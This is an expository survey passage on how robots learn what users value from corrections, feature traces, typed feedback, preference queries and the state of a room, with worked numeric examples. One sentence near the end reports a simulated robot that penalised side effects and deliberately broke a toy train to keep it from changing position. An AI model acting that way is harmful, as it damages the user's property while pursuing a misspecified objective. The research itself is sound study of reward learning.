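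*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the estimate to complete demonstrations and described its main limitation. When a person cares about a feature the robot lacks, but the robot's existing features still explain the person's input fairly well, the robot mistakes the effect of the missing feature for slight clumsiness. A longer list of features makes this more likely, because one of them is more likely to fit by chance. Only more input can expose the mistake, since a feature that fits one push by coincidence will eventually fail to fit another.

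### Teaching the missing feature

If a robot refuses to learn, the user still has the same complaint. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) instead has the robot ask the user to teach it the missing feature.

If β̂ falls below a threshold after the person pushes the robot, the robot stops and asks for *feature traces*, in which the person guides it from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the arm above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions. Since a trace isn't an attempt at the task, it can pass through places that a good delivery would avoid.

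A neural network then learns the feature by comparing states. The person has promised that the feature weakens along each trace, so any earlier state should have a higher value than any later one. Training makes this order likely under the Bradley–Terry model, with the feature's strength in place of the user's score. A trace of 31 states contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces provide 4,650 comparisons.

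Ordered pairs alone would allow one trace to start at 0.9 and another at 0.4, even though the arm was above the laptop both times. The network therefore also learns to treat all the starting points as equal to each other, and all the end points as equal to each other. Ten traces yield only 90 of these equal pairs. To keep the ordered pairs from heavily outnumbering them, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, included each equal pair five extra times, and they also gave this part of the training ten times the weight. Some features have no natural path from strongest to absent, so the person can also state how strong the feature is at either end of a trace.

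The robot adds the feature it learned from the traces to its list, with a weight of 0, and returns to the person's original push. It can now measure what the person was correcting, so the ordinary update uses the push as evidence of how much the feature matters and gives it a new weight. The robot then plans a new path and resumes the task.

#### Tests on an arm and with novice teachers

The researchers first provided the traces themselves, using a physical seven-joint arm. They taught it six features, including height above the table, closeness to a laptop and a version of personal space that extends further in front of a person than to the side. They checked each learned feature at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach the table and laptop features. A feature for passing between two objects needed more, and even then the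 network learned only its rough shape.

They then removed one feature at a time from a robot, leaving it with two others, and compared feature traces with a network that learned the missing part of the reward from complete demonstrations. The network received more data points, from demonstrations that the researchers had chosen to be informative. The reward learned from traces was still closer to the true reward for every amount of data they tried (p < 0.0001). It also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

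In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds each gave ten traces for each of three features. Because of the pandemic, they used a simulator and dragged the arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. The features they taught were much more accurate than random ones and not significantly worse than the researchers' own (p = 0.0964), though with 12 people this is weak evidence that novices teach as well as experts. When a robot lacked only one feature, a novice's version of it still led to a better reward than learning from expert demonstrations.

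In 2022, Bobu and colleagues built a whole reward out of novices' features. The errors in several noisy features added up, and the result was no longer reliably better than learning from demonstrations. The robot also had no way to reject a badly learned feature. One suggestion was to show the user a picture of what the robot had learned and let them decide whether to keep it. Participants may be decent judges of this, since those who taught all three features better than average were more confident of success before they saw the results (p = 0.001).

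Participants in the study were told which feature to teach. In a home, the user would have to work that out, and the method assumes they can because they have just corrected the robot. This seems reasonable when the correction concerns a laptop, but someone who pushes an arm away because it makes them uncomfortable may not know how to guide it from "uncomfortable" to "comfortable".

### What moving the robot cannot convey

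If a cup stands right beside the laptop, any trace that leads away from the laptop also leads away from the cup. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that neither the original feature-trace method nor any of their own models could identify from such traces which object mattered. More traces of the same kind would not help while the two objects stayed together.

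They let the user move the laptop instead. The robot repeats exactly the same motion while the user rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable, so only the object that moved can explain the improvement. One of their models learned roughly the right feature from these edits. That model measures the arm's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the arm right.

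Ngui and colleagues also tested a preference for staying away from the laptop when carrying an open cup, but not when carrying a closed one. The original method receives only positions, so it learned the same feature for both cups. Two of their models, which also received the properties of objects, learned to ignore the laptop almost completely when the cup was closed. The researchers produced all the traces and edits themselves, and it is still unknown whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop rather than the robot.

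### Describing the feature in words

A user who can say what is wrong may not need to guide the arm. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the user types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. It can then broaden the feature, for instance from laptops to all electronics, and switch off features that no longer seem relevant. The robot still learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

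The researchers compared this method with an older one by Peng, Li and colleagues that only adds features. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, scored from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, the new method scored between 0.91 and 1.00 and the older one between 0.59 and 1.00. The older method did well when the robot lacked a feature but poorly when an existing feature was too narrow. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated arm also rated the new method higher for task performance (p = 0.035) and for understanding their intent (p = 0.006). The researchers had assigned the participants' preferences, all of them sensible, such as keeping a lit candle away from tissues.

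Like the older method, the new one fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones designers are most likely to have missed. Feature traces take more work, but they don't require anyone else to find the preference reasonable. The typed method also doesn't use what a sentence implies about weights. From "Stay even further away from the laptop," the robot learns only that the laptop matters, which it had already learned, and the word "further" has no effect.

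### When the feature exists but the teaching was poor

Now suppose the robot can measure its distance from the laptop. The user demonstrates how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. Some demonstrations pass close to the laptop and others don't, so a standard learner gives that distance little weight. The user may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too occupied with the cup to show it. In the second case, laptop distance is an *underspecified feature*, one that matters to the user but was taught poorly.

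*Robots That Know What to Ask*, by the same three researchers as *Asking Smarter Questions*, models this by giving each feature i its own rationality factor βᵢ, which stands for how carefully the user attended to it:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

As with a single β, only the product of factor and weight affects the behaviour, so a weight of 5 with an attention factor of 0.1 produces the same behaviour as a weight of 0.5 with a factor of 1. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about wᵢ, and the robot has to go back to the user.

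#### Finding the feature to ask about

The demonstrations can at least suggest which features the user neglects. A feature the user attends to should stay fairly constant across demonstrations, while a neglected one should vary. But a variance that is high for the tilt of a cup may be normal for distance from a laptop. The researchers therefore simulated users who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when a user attended to it and when they didn't. For real demonstrations, the program considers each possible set of neglected features and picks the one that best explains the observed variances.

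Four features have 16 possible subsets and eight have 256, so the program first asks a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that don't matter. The model is instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would often lead to a clearly bad result. This reduces pointless questions about the fork and the marker, but the program will never ask about the fork even when a user is unusually concerned about it.

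The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle, say, distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from the combined data, it treats the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else. It does the reverse for the original ones. (Merker and colleagues use the same detection step to choose preference queries instead.)

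In simulation, the user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. The method recovered the reward faster than asking about random features did, and it came close to a version that knew in advance which features the user had neglected. When the neglected feature was height above the table, there was little to recover, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to be low enough anyway.

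#### Did naming the feature help people teach?

Twelve people also took part in a study with a physical robot arm. Each gave demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot attempt the task, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after participants heard the feature. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

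These changes are small, and the explanation doesn't account for all of them. When the researchers learned the reward from the same explained demonstrations without the special weighting, it got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue, reasonably, that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told the user what to focus on. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from interpreting each demonstration according to what it was meant to teach, and there is only weak evidence that the demonstrations themselves were more useful.

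People changed what they did when the robot named a feature. They mostly reported focusing on that feature, and the other features varied more. By contrast, after watching the robot's attempt, they often misjudged which feature was the problem. But users can't tell from a feature's name what the robot is uncertain about. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance and moved closer, while others moved as far away as they could.

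The study tested only part of the method. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it, and participants were told to care about all four features, so the study didn't test what happens when a user is indifferent to the laptop. In principle, that user's new demonstrations would vary as much as the old ones and the feature's weight would stay low, but someone asked to focus on a laptop may well keep well away from it just because the robot mentioned it. The researchers suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters, which would be quicker.

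### What each method asks of the user

| Method | What the user does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning less from unexplained pushes | Pushes the arm, and pushes again whenever the problem returns | A missing feature, if a known one happens to explain the push |
| Feature traces | Pushes once, then guides the arm about ten times for each feature | Anything outside the robot's inputs, such as whether a cup is open |
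| Typed corrections | Types a sentence for each problem; the robot also needs demonstrations | Preferences that common sense wouldn't suggest |
| Targeted demonstrations | Gives about ten demonstrations, then a few more about a named feature | Features that are not on the list, or that the language model removed |

The studies fixed the number of traces, corrections or demonstrations in advance, so they did not measure how long a user would need to get the behaviour they wanted. They therefore don't show whether typing is the least work and tracing the most, as they appear to be. In the physical-arm study, an explanation naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Participants rated it at 25.6 out of 100 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot's attempt. They still had to move the same arm the same number of times. Five participants liked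 the explanation best, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt and two wanted no guidance.

The extra work a false alarm creates for the user also depends on how the robot responds. A clumsy push about a known feature can produce a low β̂. A robot that only learns less from that push will need another one, but a robot that collects feature traces will ask for ten demonstrations of a feature it already has. The experiments used a threshold of 0.1 without extensive tuning. A sensible value presumably depends on how much teaching a user will tolerate.

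A missing feature can also look like a badly taught one. Suppose a user steers the robot around a phone, but the robot has a feature only for laptops. Its distance from the laptop will vary with the phone's position, so it may ask for demonstrations about a laptop the user never cared about. To avoid this, the robot could first use Bobu and colleagues' 2020 estimate to check how well its whole list of features explains the demonstrations, and ask about a particular feature only if the list explains them well enough.

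## How can choices between behaviours reveal what a user values?

A user who would struggle to demonstrate a good coffee delivery can still watch two deliveries and pick the better one. Asking a user to choose between trajectories like these is called a *preference query*. The answer shows only which trajectory the user liked more. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes this as an important limitation of learning from comparisons. Much of the research is therefore about which trajectories to show next.

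### Updating a belief about the weights

The robot starts with a *belief*, which gives a probability to each set of feature weights the user might have. After an answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a user with those weights would have answered that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

new P(w) ∝ P(answer | w) × old P(w)

The Bradley–Terry model gives P(answer | w). Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to its user being the speed-minded coffee drinker, with weights (0.8, 0.2), and 0.5 to its user being the laptop-minded one, with weights (0.3, 0.7). It uses a rationality factor of 5. The robot shows routes A and B, and the user picks B.

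A laptop-minded user scores B higher by 0.31, so they would pick it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.31)) = 0.825. A speed-minded user scores B lower by 0.34 and would pick it with probability 0.154. If the user picks B, the probability that they are laptop-minded rises from 0.50 to 0.825 / (0.825 + 0.154), or about 0.84.

Suppose the robot had instead asked the user to choose between B and a route C that is slower (0.1 for speed) and closer to the laptop (0.5 for clearance). The speed-minded user would pick B 83% of the time and the laptop-minded user 86% of the time. If the user picks B, the probability that they are laptop-minded rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. If they pick C, the less likely choice, it falls only to 0.45.

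In practice, weights can take any value, so the robot works with a random sample of candidates. It usually assumes that answers are independent once the weights are fixed. So if it showed A and B again and the user still picked B, the probability would rise to 0.97, even if the user had just remembered their first answer.

### Choosing a question by information gain

*Information gain* is the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two entropies:

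information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the user will pick. The second measures how unsure the user would be, averaged over the candidate weights. The gain is 1.00 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for routes A and B, and about 0.001 bits for B and C.

The second term keeps the robot from asking questions the user can't answer. Suppose a user's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under an older rule, *volume removal*, the robot picks questions to eliminate as many candidates as possible, so it might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. This splits the candidates in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical trajectories are an optimal question under volume removal. Their information gain is zero, because the user would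 be as unsure which to choose as the robot is about the user's answer.

The researchers tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005). In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

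A robot cannot search every possible pair of movements, and *CRED* (2026) calls generating good pairs a major challenge. Bıyık and colleagues had the robot pick from 500,000 random pairs. They also scored trajectories with a weighted sum of features, which cannot represent a user's preference for medium speed unless someone adds a feature for closeness to that speed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) keeps the information-gain rule but replaces the sum with a neural network. The network can represent more preferences, but more must be learned from the user's answers.

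### Choosing a question by regret

A user with weights (0.6, 0.4) prefers route A, as does the speed-minded user. If A and B are the only routes, the robot has no reason to find out which of these two users it is serving. Information gain is still higher for questions that distinguish them, because it measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the weights. The robot can instead measure *regret*, which is how much the user loses if the robot acts on the wrong weights.

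Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use *minimax regret*. For each policy, they find the possible reward function under which it falls furthest short of the best policy, and they choose the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest:

minimax regret = min over policies, max over rewards, of (best value − this policy's value)

If the robot had to choose a coffee route now, it would choose A, because A could score 0.31 less than the best route for a user who cares most about the laptop, while B could score 0.34 less for a user who cares most about speed. Under a more pessimistic rule based only on each route's lowest possible score, the robot would choose B, because B scores at least 0.50 and A could score 0.44.

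Regan and Boutilier's program has the user say whether the reward for one action in one situation is above a certain number. It picks an action whose reward is still very uncertain and which is taken often under either the current policy or the rival policy that would make the user regret the current one most. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, fewer than 100 yes-or-no answers brought minimax regret to zero on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards still unresolved. Always choosing the most uncertain reward left only 15.6% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. The program could therefore prove that its policy was the best while much of what the user valued remained uncertain. The method assumes that every answer is correct, so a single mistake could permanently rule out the user's real reward function.

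Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, apply regret to choices between trajectories and allow for mistakes. They look for two plausible sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, such that acting on one would be costly if the other were true. The robot then shows the best trajectory for each. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write the quantity to maximise in terms of rewards:

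P(w₁) × P(w₂) × (loss if the robot acts on w₁ but w₂ is true + loss if it acts on w₂ but w₁ is true)

For the two coffee drinkers, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.31 + 0.34) = 0.16.

#### When the rules disagree

In a simulated driving task with four features, information gain estimated the true weights more accurately than maximum regret. But maximum regret found better paths from the second to the eighth of ten questions, and information gain was slightly ahead only in the last two. The difference in path quality was larger for a mobile robot with 19 unknown weights. Both rules estimated the weights poorly, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. With information gain, the average path was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight questions.

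Maximum regret also produced easier questions in the driving task. The simulated user had a 94% chance of answering them correctly, compared with 84% for questions chosen by information gain. Wilde and colleagues did not test maximum regret with people. The method also requires the robot to compute the best trajectory for any set of weights, which may be impractical for an arm with many joints.

The unresolved weights could matter later. In another kitchen, a detour might lose 0.3 in speed and gain 0.6 in clearance. The speed-minded user would reject it, but the user with weights (0.6, 0.4) would take it. In principle, this favours information gain, since a robot that knows the exact weights can act well anywhere, but a few questions rarely reveal them. In Wilde and colleagues' driving task, the error in the learned path predicted performance in new scenes much better than the error in the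 weights (correlations of 0.92 and 0.28). For the mobile robot, neither error predicted performance in new scenes, because each feature described one particular area of the building.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose what the robot needs to get right, such as the ranking of trajectories in the place where it will work. The robot then asks the question that should bring its remaining candidate rewards closest to agreement on that. In one simulation, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers transferred the reward to a different model of arm. With their rule for choosing questions, the robot learned a more useful reward than with information gain, which ignores where the robot will work. They also proved that information gain is a special case of their rule. The main drawback of their rule is that someone has to know roughly where the robot will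 be used.

### How much can the robot trust the answers?

People don't always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses from a language model and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of the 75 comparisons. We would expect this result if each person had a favourite in every pair and picked it with a probability of about 80% each time. This is close to the coffee drinkers' behaviour with a rationality factor of 5, though text responses may be harder or easier to compare than robot movements.

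The same figure could also come from people who have firm preferences about some pairs and guess on the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests checking whether each person answers a repeated question the same way, and treats agreement near 50% as a sign that they have no real opinion. A robot can also let people answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations.

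The Bradley–Terry model may also misrepresent what people compare. It usually assumes that they prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward, but they may instead judge how good the decisions were. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two clips of a car that earns rewards for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One clip has the higher total reward, but the other shows better driving decisions. A robot that is wrong about how the user chose between them will learn the wrong reward, even if the user chose carefully.

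Fatigue makes the errors less random. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled text in batches. The average length of their runs of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, although one person's trend was weak. If a tired user keeps clicking the left-hand option, a robot that updates by Bayes' rule will count each click as new evidence about the weights.

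Bıyık and colleagues therefore give each question a penalty, measured in bits, and stop when every remaining question has a penalty larger than its information gain. In the coffee example, comparing A and B has an information gain of 0.35 bits at first and 0.19 bits after the user has picked B once. If each question had a penalty of 0.25 bits and this were the best one available, the robot would ask it once and stop. They proved that this rule is optimal under their assumptions, but somebody still has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth.

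### Correcting the starting belief

If the user has already given demonstrations, the robot can use them to form its starting belief. But that belief may be wrong about any features the demonstrations leave underspecified, and the robot will then waste its first questions correcting it.

Merker and colleagues correct the belief before the robot asks anything. They first approximate it with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, then change it according to how well the demonstrations taught each feature:

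- For well-taught features, the robot keeps the estimated weights and its uncertainty about them.
- For underspecified features, it discards the estimates and starts with a flat belief, which favours no particular weight.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes that the weights are close to zero.

A language model classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant ten times. The more often it classifies a feature as irrelevant, the more tightly the belief is concentrated around zero. Suppose the typical precision (one divided by the variance) for well-taught features is 20, and the model classifies the apple as irrelevant nine times out of ten. The precision for the apple is then 0.9 × 20 = 18.

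The information-gain rule is unchanged, but it now tends to pick trajectories that differ in the underspecified features, because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns those features.

The robot can also add an explanation. For instance, it says that it is uncertain about distance to the laptop and asks the user to "focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." When it interprets the answer, it assumes the user ignored every other feature and sets the rationality factor for those features to zero.

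#### Simulations

The researchers simulated the coffee scene and a scene in which an arm carries a utensil near a stove and a person. In each scene, the demonstrations neglected one or two of four relevant features, which gave 20 combinations across the two scenes. The baseline also used information gain but started from the uncorrected belief.

Averaged over all the combinations, trajectories chosen with the corrected belief earned 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them, but the averages are a better guide to what a user could expect. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading information about the neglected ones. When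 the program wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information, and the robot did worse at first, until the user's answers made up for the loss.

They also had a physical arm carry a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a cat, using rewards learned in simulation. When the demonstrations neglected the cat, the comparison method still brought the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions. When they neglected the direction of the blade, even random questions worked about as well as the new method. The trajectories included many different blade angles but fewer paths that avoided both the cat and the stove, so useful comparisons about the blade were easier to find.

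#### What the explanation leaves out

In simulation, the explanations helped at first but later hurt performance. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The comparison method levelled off at a lower performance with explanations than without them.

In the coffee example, both users will probably choose B if they follow the instruction to think only about the laptop, because both would rather keep the coffee away from it. The probability of B is 0.67 for the speed-minded user and 0.92 for the laptop-minded one. Choosing B therefore raises the probability that the user is laptop-minded from 0.50 to only 0.58, instead of 0.84. The instruction makes it easier to learn that clearance is good, but harder to learn how much speed the user would give up for it.

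#### The user study

Twelve people each answered 80 questions about the coffee scene, 20 in each of four conditions: with or without the corrected belief, and with or without explanations. In each condition, ten questions were about a robot that had been badly taught about the laptop and ten were about one that had been badly taught about the person.

The corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002), made their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026), and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 points out of 100. Without an explanation, the corrected belief made no difference to workload.

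Participants did not significantly prefer explanations (p = 0.231), and some felt constrained by them. One liked deciding how to balance the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. These complaints seem reasonable, since the robot was asking them to ignore the trade-off between features.

These participants reported much less physical demand than an earlier group who had guided an arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100). Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.205).

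#### Does the explanation steer the answer?

An explanation that asks users to focus on one feature is meant to influence their answers, but it might lead them to express a preference they don't have rather than help them express one they do. Merker and colleagues' study can't show which happens, because they told participants beforehand to keep the coffee away from the laptop and the person. Once the robot also asked participants to focus on the laptop, the correct answer was usually the trajectory further from it. This may explain why explanations still helped people after ten questions, although the simulations suggested they would have begun to do harm by then. Without an explanation, the simulated users weighed all the features, whereas real people might forget one unless reminded.

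Someone who doesn't care about the laptop would still have had to click one of two buttons. The robot would attribute that choice to the laptop, and its flat starting belief would do little to correct the mistake. An "about equal" button would help.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the wording of a question can change people's choices, although the effect was significant only in some of their settings. They consider this useful because a designer can get people to answer the way the learning algorithm assumes. Training people to answer this way worked more reliably in the original task, but in a follow-up with a new task, participants trained on one of the models did not follow it at all, possibly because of fatigue. Merker and colleagues' explanation is a similar intervention, and it works only if users ignore the other features. If someone picks a trajectory because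 it keeps the cup upright, the robot will still attribute the choice to the laptop.

### Letting the user see progress

As a robot using information gain narrows down the weights, it keeps showing the user trajectories that it scores about equally, because it can't predict which one they will choose. Dennler and colleagues show geometrically that, with a weighted-sum reward, these trajectories tend to be mediocre. The robot may have learned to hand over a cup very well, but the user keeps seeing unimpressive handovers and may conclude that it isn't learning.

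A different approach, *CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), searches directly for better behaviour. It draws candidate trajectories from a bell-shaped distribution over the features, and the user ranks them. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution towards the candidates the user ranked highly and widens the search in promising directions. The behaviour improves visibly, but the candidates often look alike, which makes them hard to rank.

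Dennler and colleagues' method, *CMA-ES-IG*, draws many candidates from the same distribution, sorts them into clusters and shows the user the centre of each cluster. The user's ranking updates both the search and a Bayesian belief about the weights. The "IG" stands for information gain, but the algorithm doesn't calculate it. It relies on the clusters being far enough apart for the user to distinguish the options. This is much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds to produce a question with 32 features, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

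The researchers simulated 100 users, each of whom ranked four trajectories 30 times. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, on average, over the whole session. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

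Information gain was more accurate than CMA-ES-IG with few features and less accurate with many. CMA-ES-IG showed users better trajectories in every case (p < 0.01). Dennler and colleagues report that in four further simulations, including driving and designing a robot's voice, the accuracy of CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 below that of the other methods. However, their averages for the voice task differ by 0.05 (0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain).

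Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach two physical robots. One was an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was a small tabletop robot that expressed happiness, sadness or anger through gestures. Participants ranked three trajectories at a time according to their own taste.

Participants rated how well the robot adapted to them at 5.18 out of 8 with CMA-ES-IG, significantly higher than with CMA-ES (4.69) or information gain (4.48). They also rated CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES (5.50 against 4.87, p = 0.016), but not significantly easier than information gain (5.13). When they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63.

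The study could not measure how accurately the robots had learned participants' weights, because nobody knew the true weights. It described handovers with four features and gestures with six. Information gain had been the more accurate method in simulations with four and eight features, so participants may have preferred a method that learned their tastes slightly less well but let them watch the robot improve. That could be worthwhile for users who can stop at any time, because someone who sees no progress may give up before the more accurate method has finished learning.

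## When should an agent infer a preference, and when should it ask?

A software agent is booking a flight, and its user's past bookings suggest an aisle seat without settling the matter. Suppose the wrong seat would cost the user 10 units of annoyance and a question would cost 1. If the agent is 80% sure, guessing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it should just book the seat. In general, it should ask when

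chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

With these numbers, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% confident. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking a question, such as booking a non-refundable flight on the wrong day, the threshold rises to 99%. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold falls to 50%. An agent that uses one confidence threshold for every decision will therefore ask too often about trivial things or too rarely about serious ones.

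The trade-off is older than language models. Horvitz discussed it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) with the example of LookOut, an email assistant that had to decide when to offer help scheduling a meeting.

### What an answer is worth

The simple rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also works for partial answers. The agent compares the best result it can expect if it acts now with the best it can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The difference is the *value of information*, and the agent asks only if it outweighs the burden of asking.

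The value of information is zero when no answer would change what the agent does. If a coffee robot can't tell which of two users it is serving, but both prefer route A, asking wouldn't change its route. The question could still have positive information gain, because the robot would learn who the user is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same idea to test software agents. A solver computes how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if a fact stayed unknown, and the test includes facts that wouldn't change the plan.

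In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model estimates how likely each possible wish is and how the user would answer a question if they had that wish. They tested it on guessing an animal (worth 1 point), diagnosing an illness (worth 10), choosing flights, and shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives needed retuning whenever the penalty for asking a question changed. In one set of tests, the best confidence threshold was 0.9 when the penalty was 0.01 points and 0.5 when it was 0.10.

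With a penalty of 0.20 per question, however, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't lose on average by asking, so this one probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also apply the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The tenth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

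Mistakes can also be easy to fix. If the user can say "no, the aisle" before the agent pays, the loss from a wrong guess might be 3 instead of 10. The agent that is 80% sure then has an expected loss of 0.6 and should go ahead. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in the calculation. When simulated users could correct the answers to ambiguous questions, its method was the only one tested that needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

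They also tested the method on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". For users it had no examples of, it satisfied 56% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When it had examples of other users' preferences, it also beat an agent that always asked. Without them, it did about as well as that agent while asking about one-eleventh as many questions.

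### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

An agent can often learn what it needs without asking. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged their home to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

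To turn this into a calculation, the robot considers possible sets of feature weights for Alice. For each set, it works out how likely she would have been to leave the room in its present state:

P(room as it is | weights) = sum of P(past | weights) over all pasts that end in this room

It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chose actions that were good according to her weights. Starting from a mild assumption that weights are small, it then looks for the weights that best explain the state of the room. It adds these to the weights implied by her instruction.

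Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and someone who cared would never break it. If Alice didn't care, the probability that the vase would still be intact after 20 days would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase intact should therefore be 89% sure that she cares after 20 days, and 96% sure after 30. Even at 89%, it has little reason to ask, because if it is wrong, it will only have taken a short detour. By contrast, walking on the carpet leaves no trace in this example, so the robot can learn little from the room about whether Alice minds it.

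The method can also tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. In another test, a battery-powered toy train is still running, and only one of the two spare batteries that were there when Alice started is left. The robot infers that Alice wants the train to keep running, so it delivers the last battery, although she only asked it to go to the door. Two simpler robots, which penalised side effects in general, let the train stop. In a related test, one of them deliberately broke the train to keep it from changing position.

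#### What the room leaves out

An intact vase is evidence that Alice cared about it only if she might have broken it. When Shah and colleagues placed the vase far from any path she would have taken, the robot learned nothing about her preference and walked through the vase. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the routes she might have taken went past it.

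The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, and if it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but misjudges what she wants done. If Alice had a few minutes, two apples in a basket suggest that she is interested in picking apples, but if she had all day, they suggest that she isn't.

All of these tests used small grid worlds, where the researchers supplied the features and the robot knew exactly what every action would do. The inferred weights tend to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with most instructions. Shah and colleagues added these weights to the ones representing the instructions, but they suggest that a robot could instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask what she wants.

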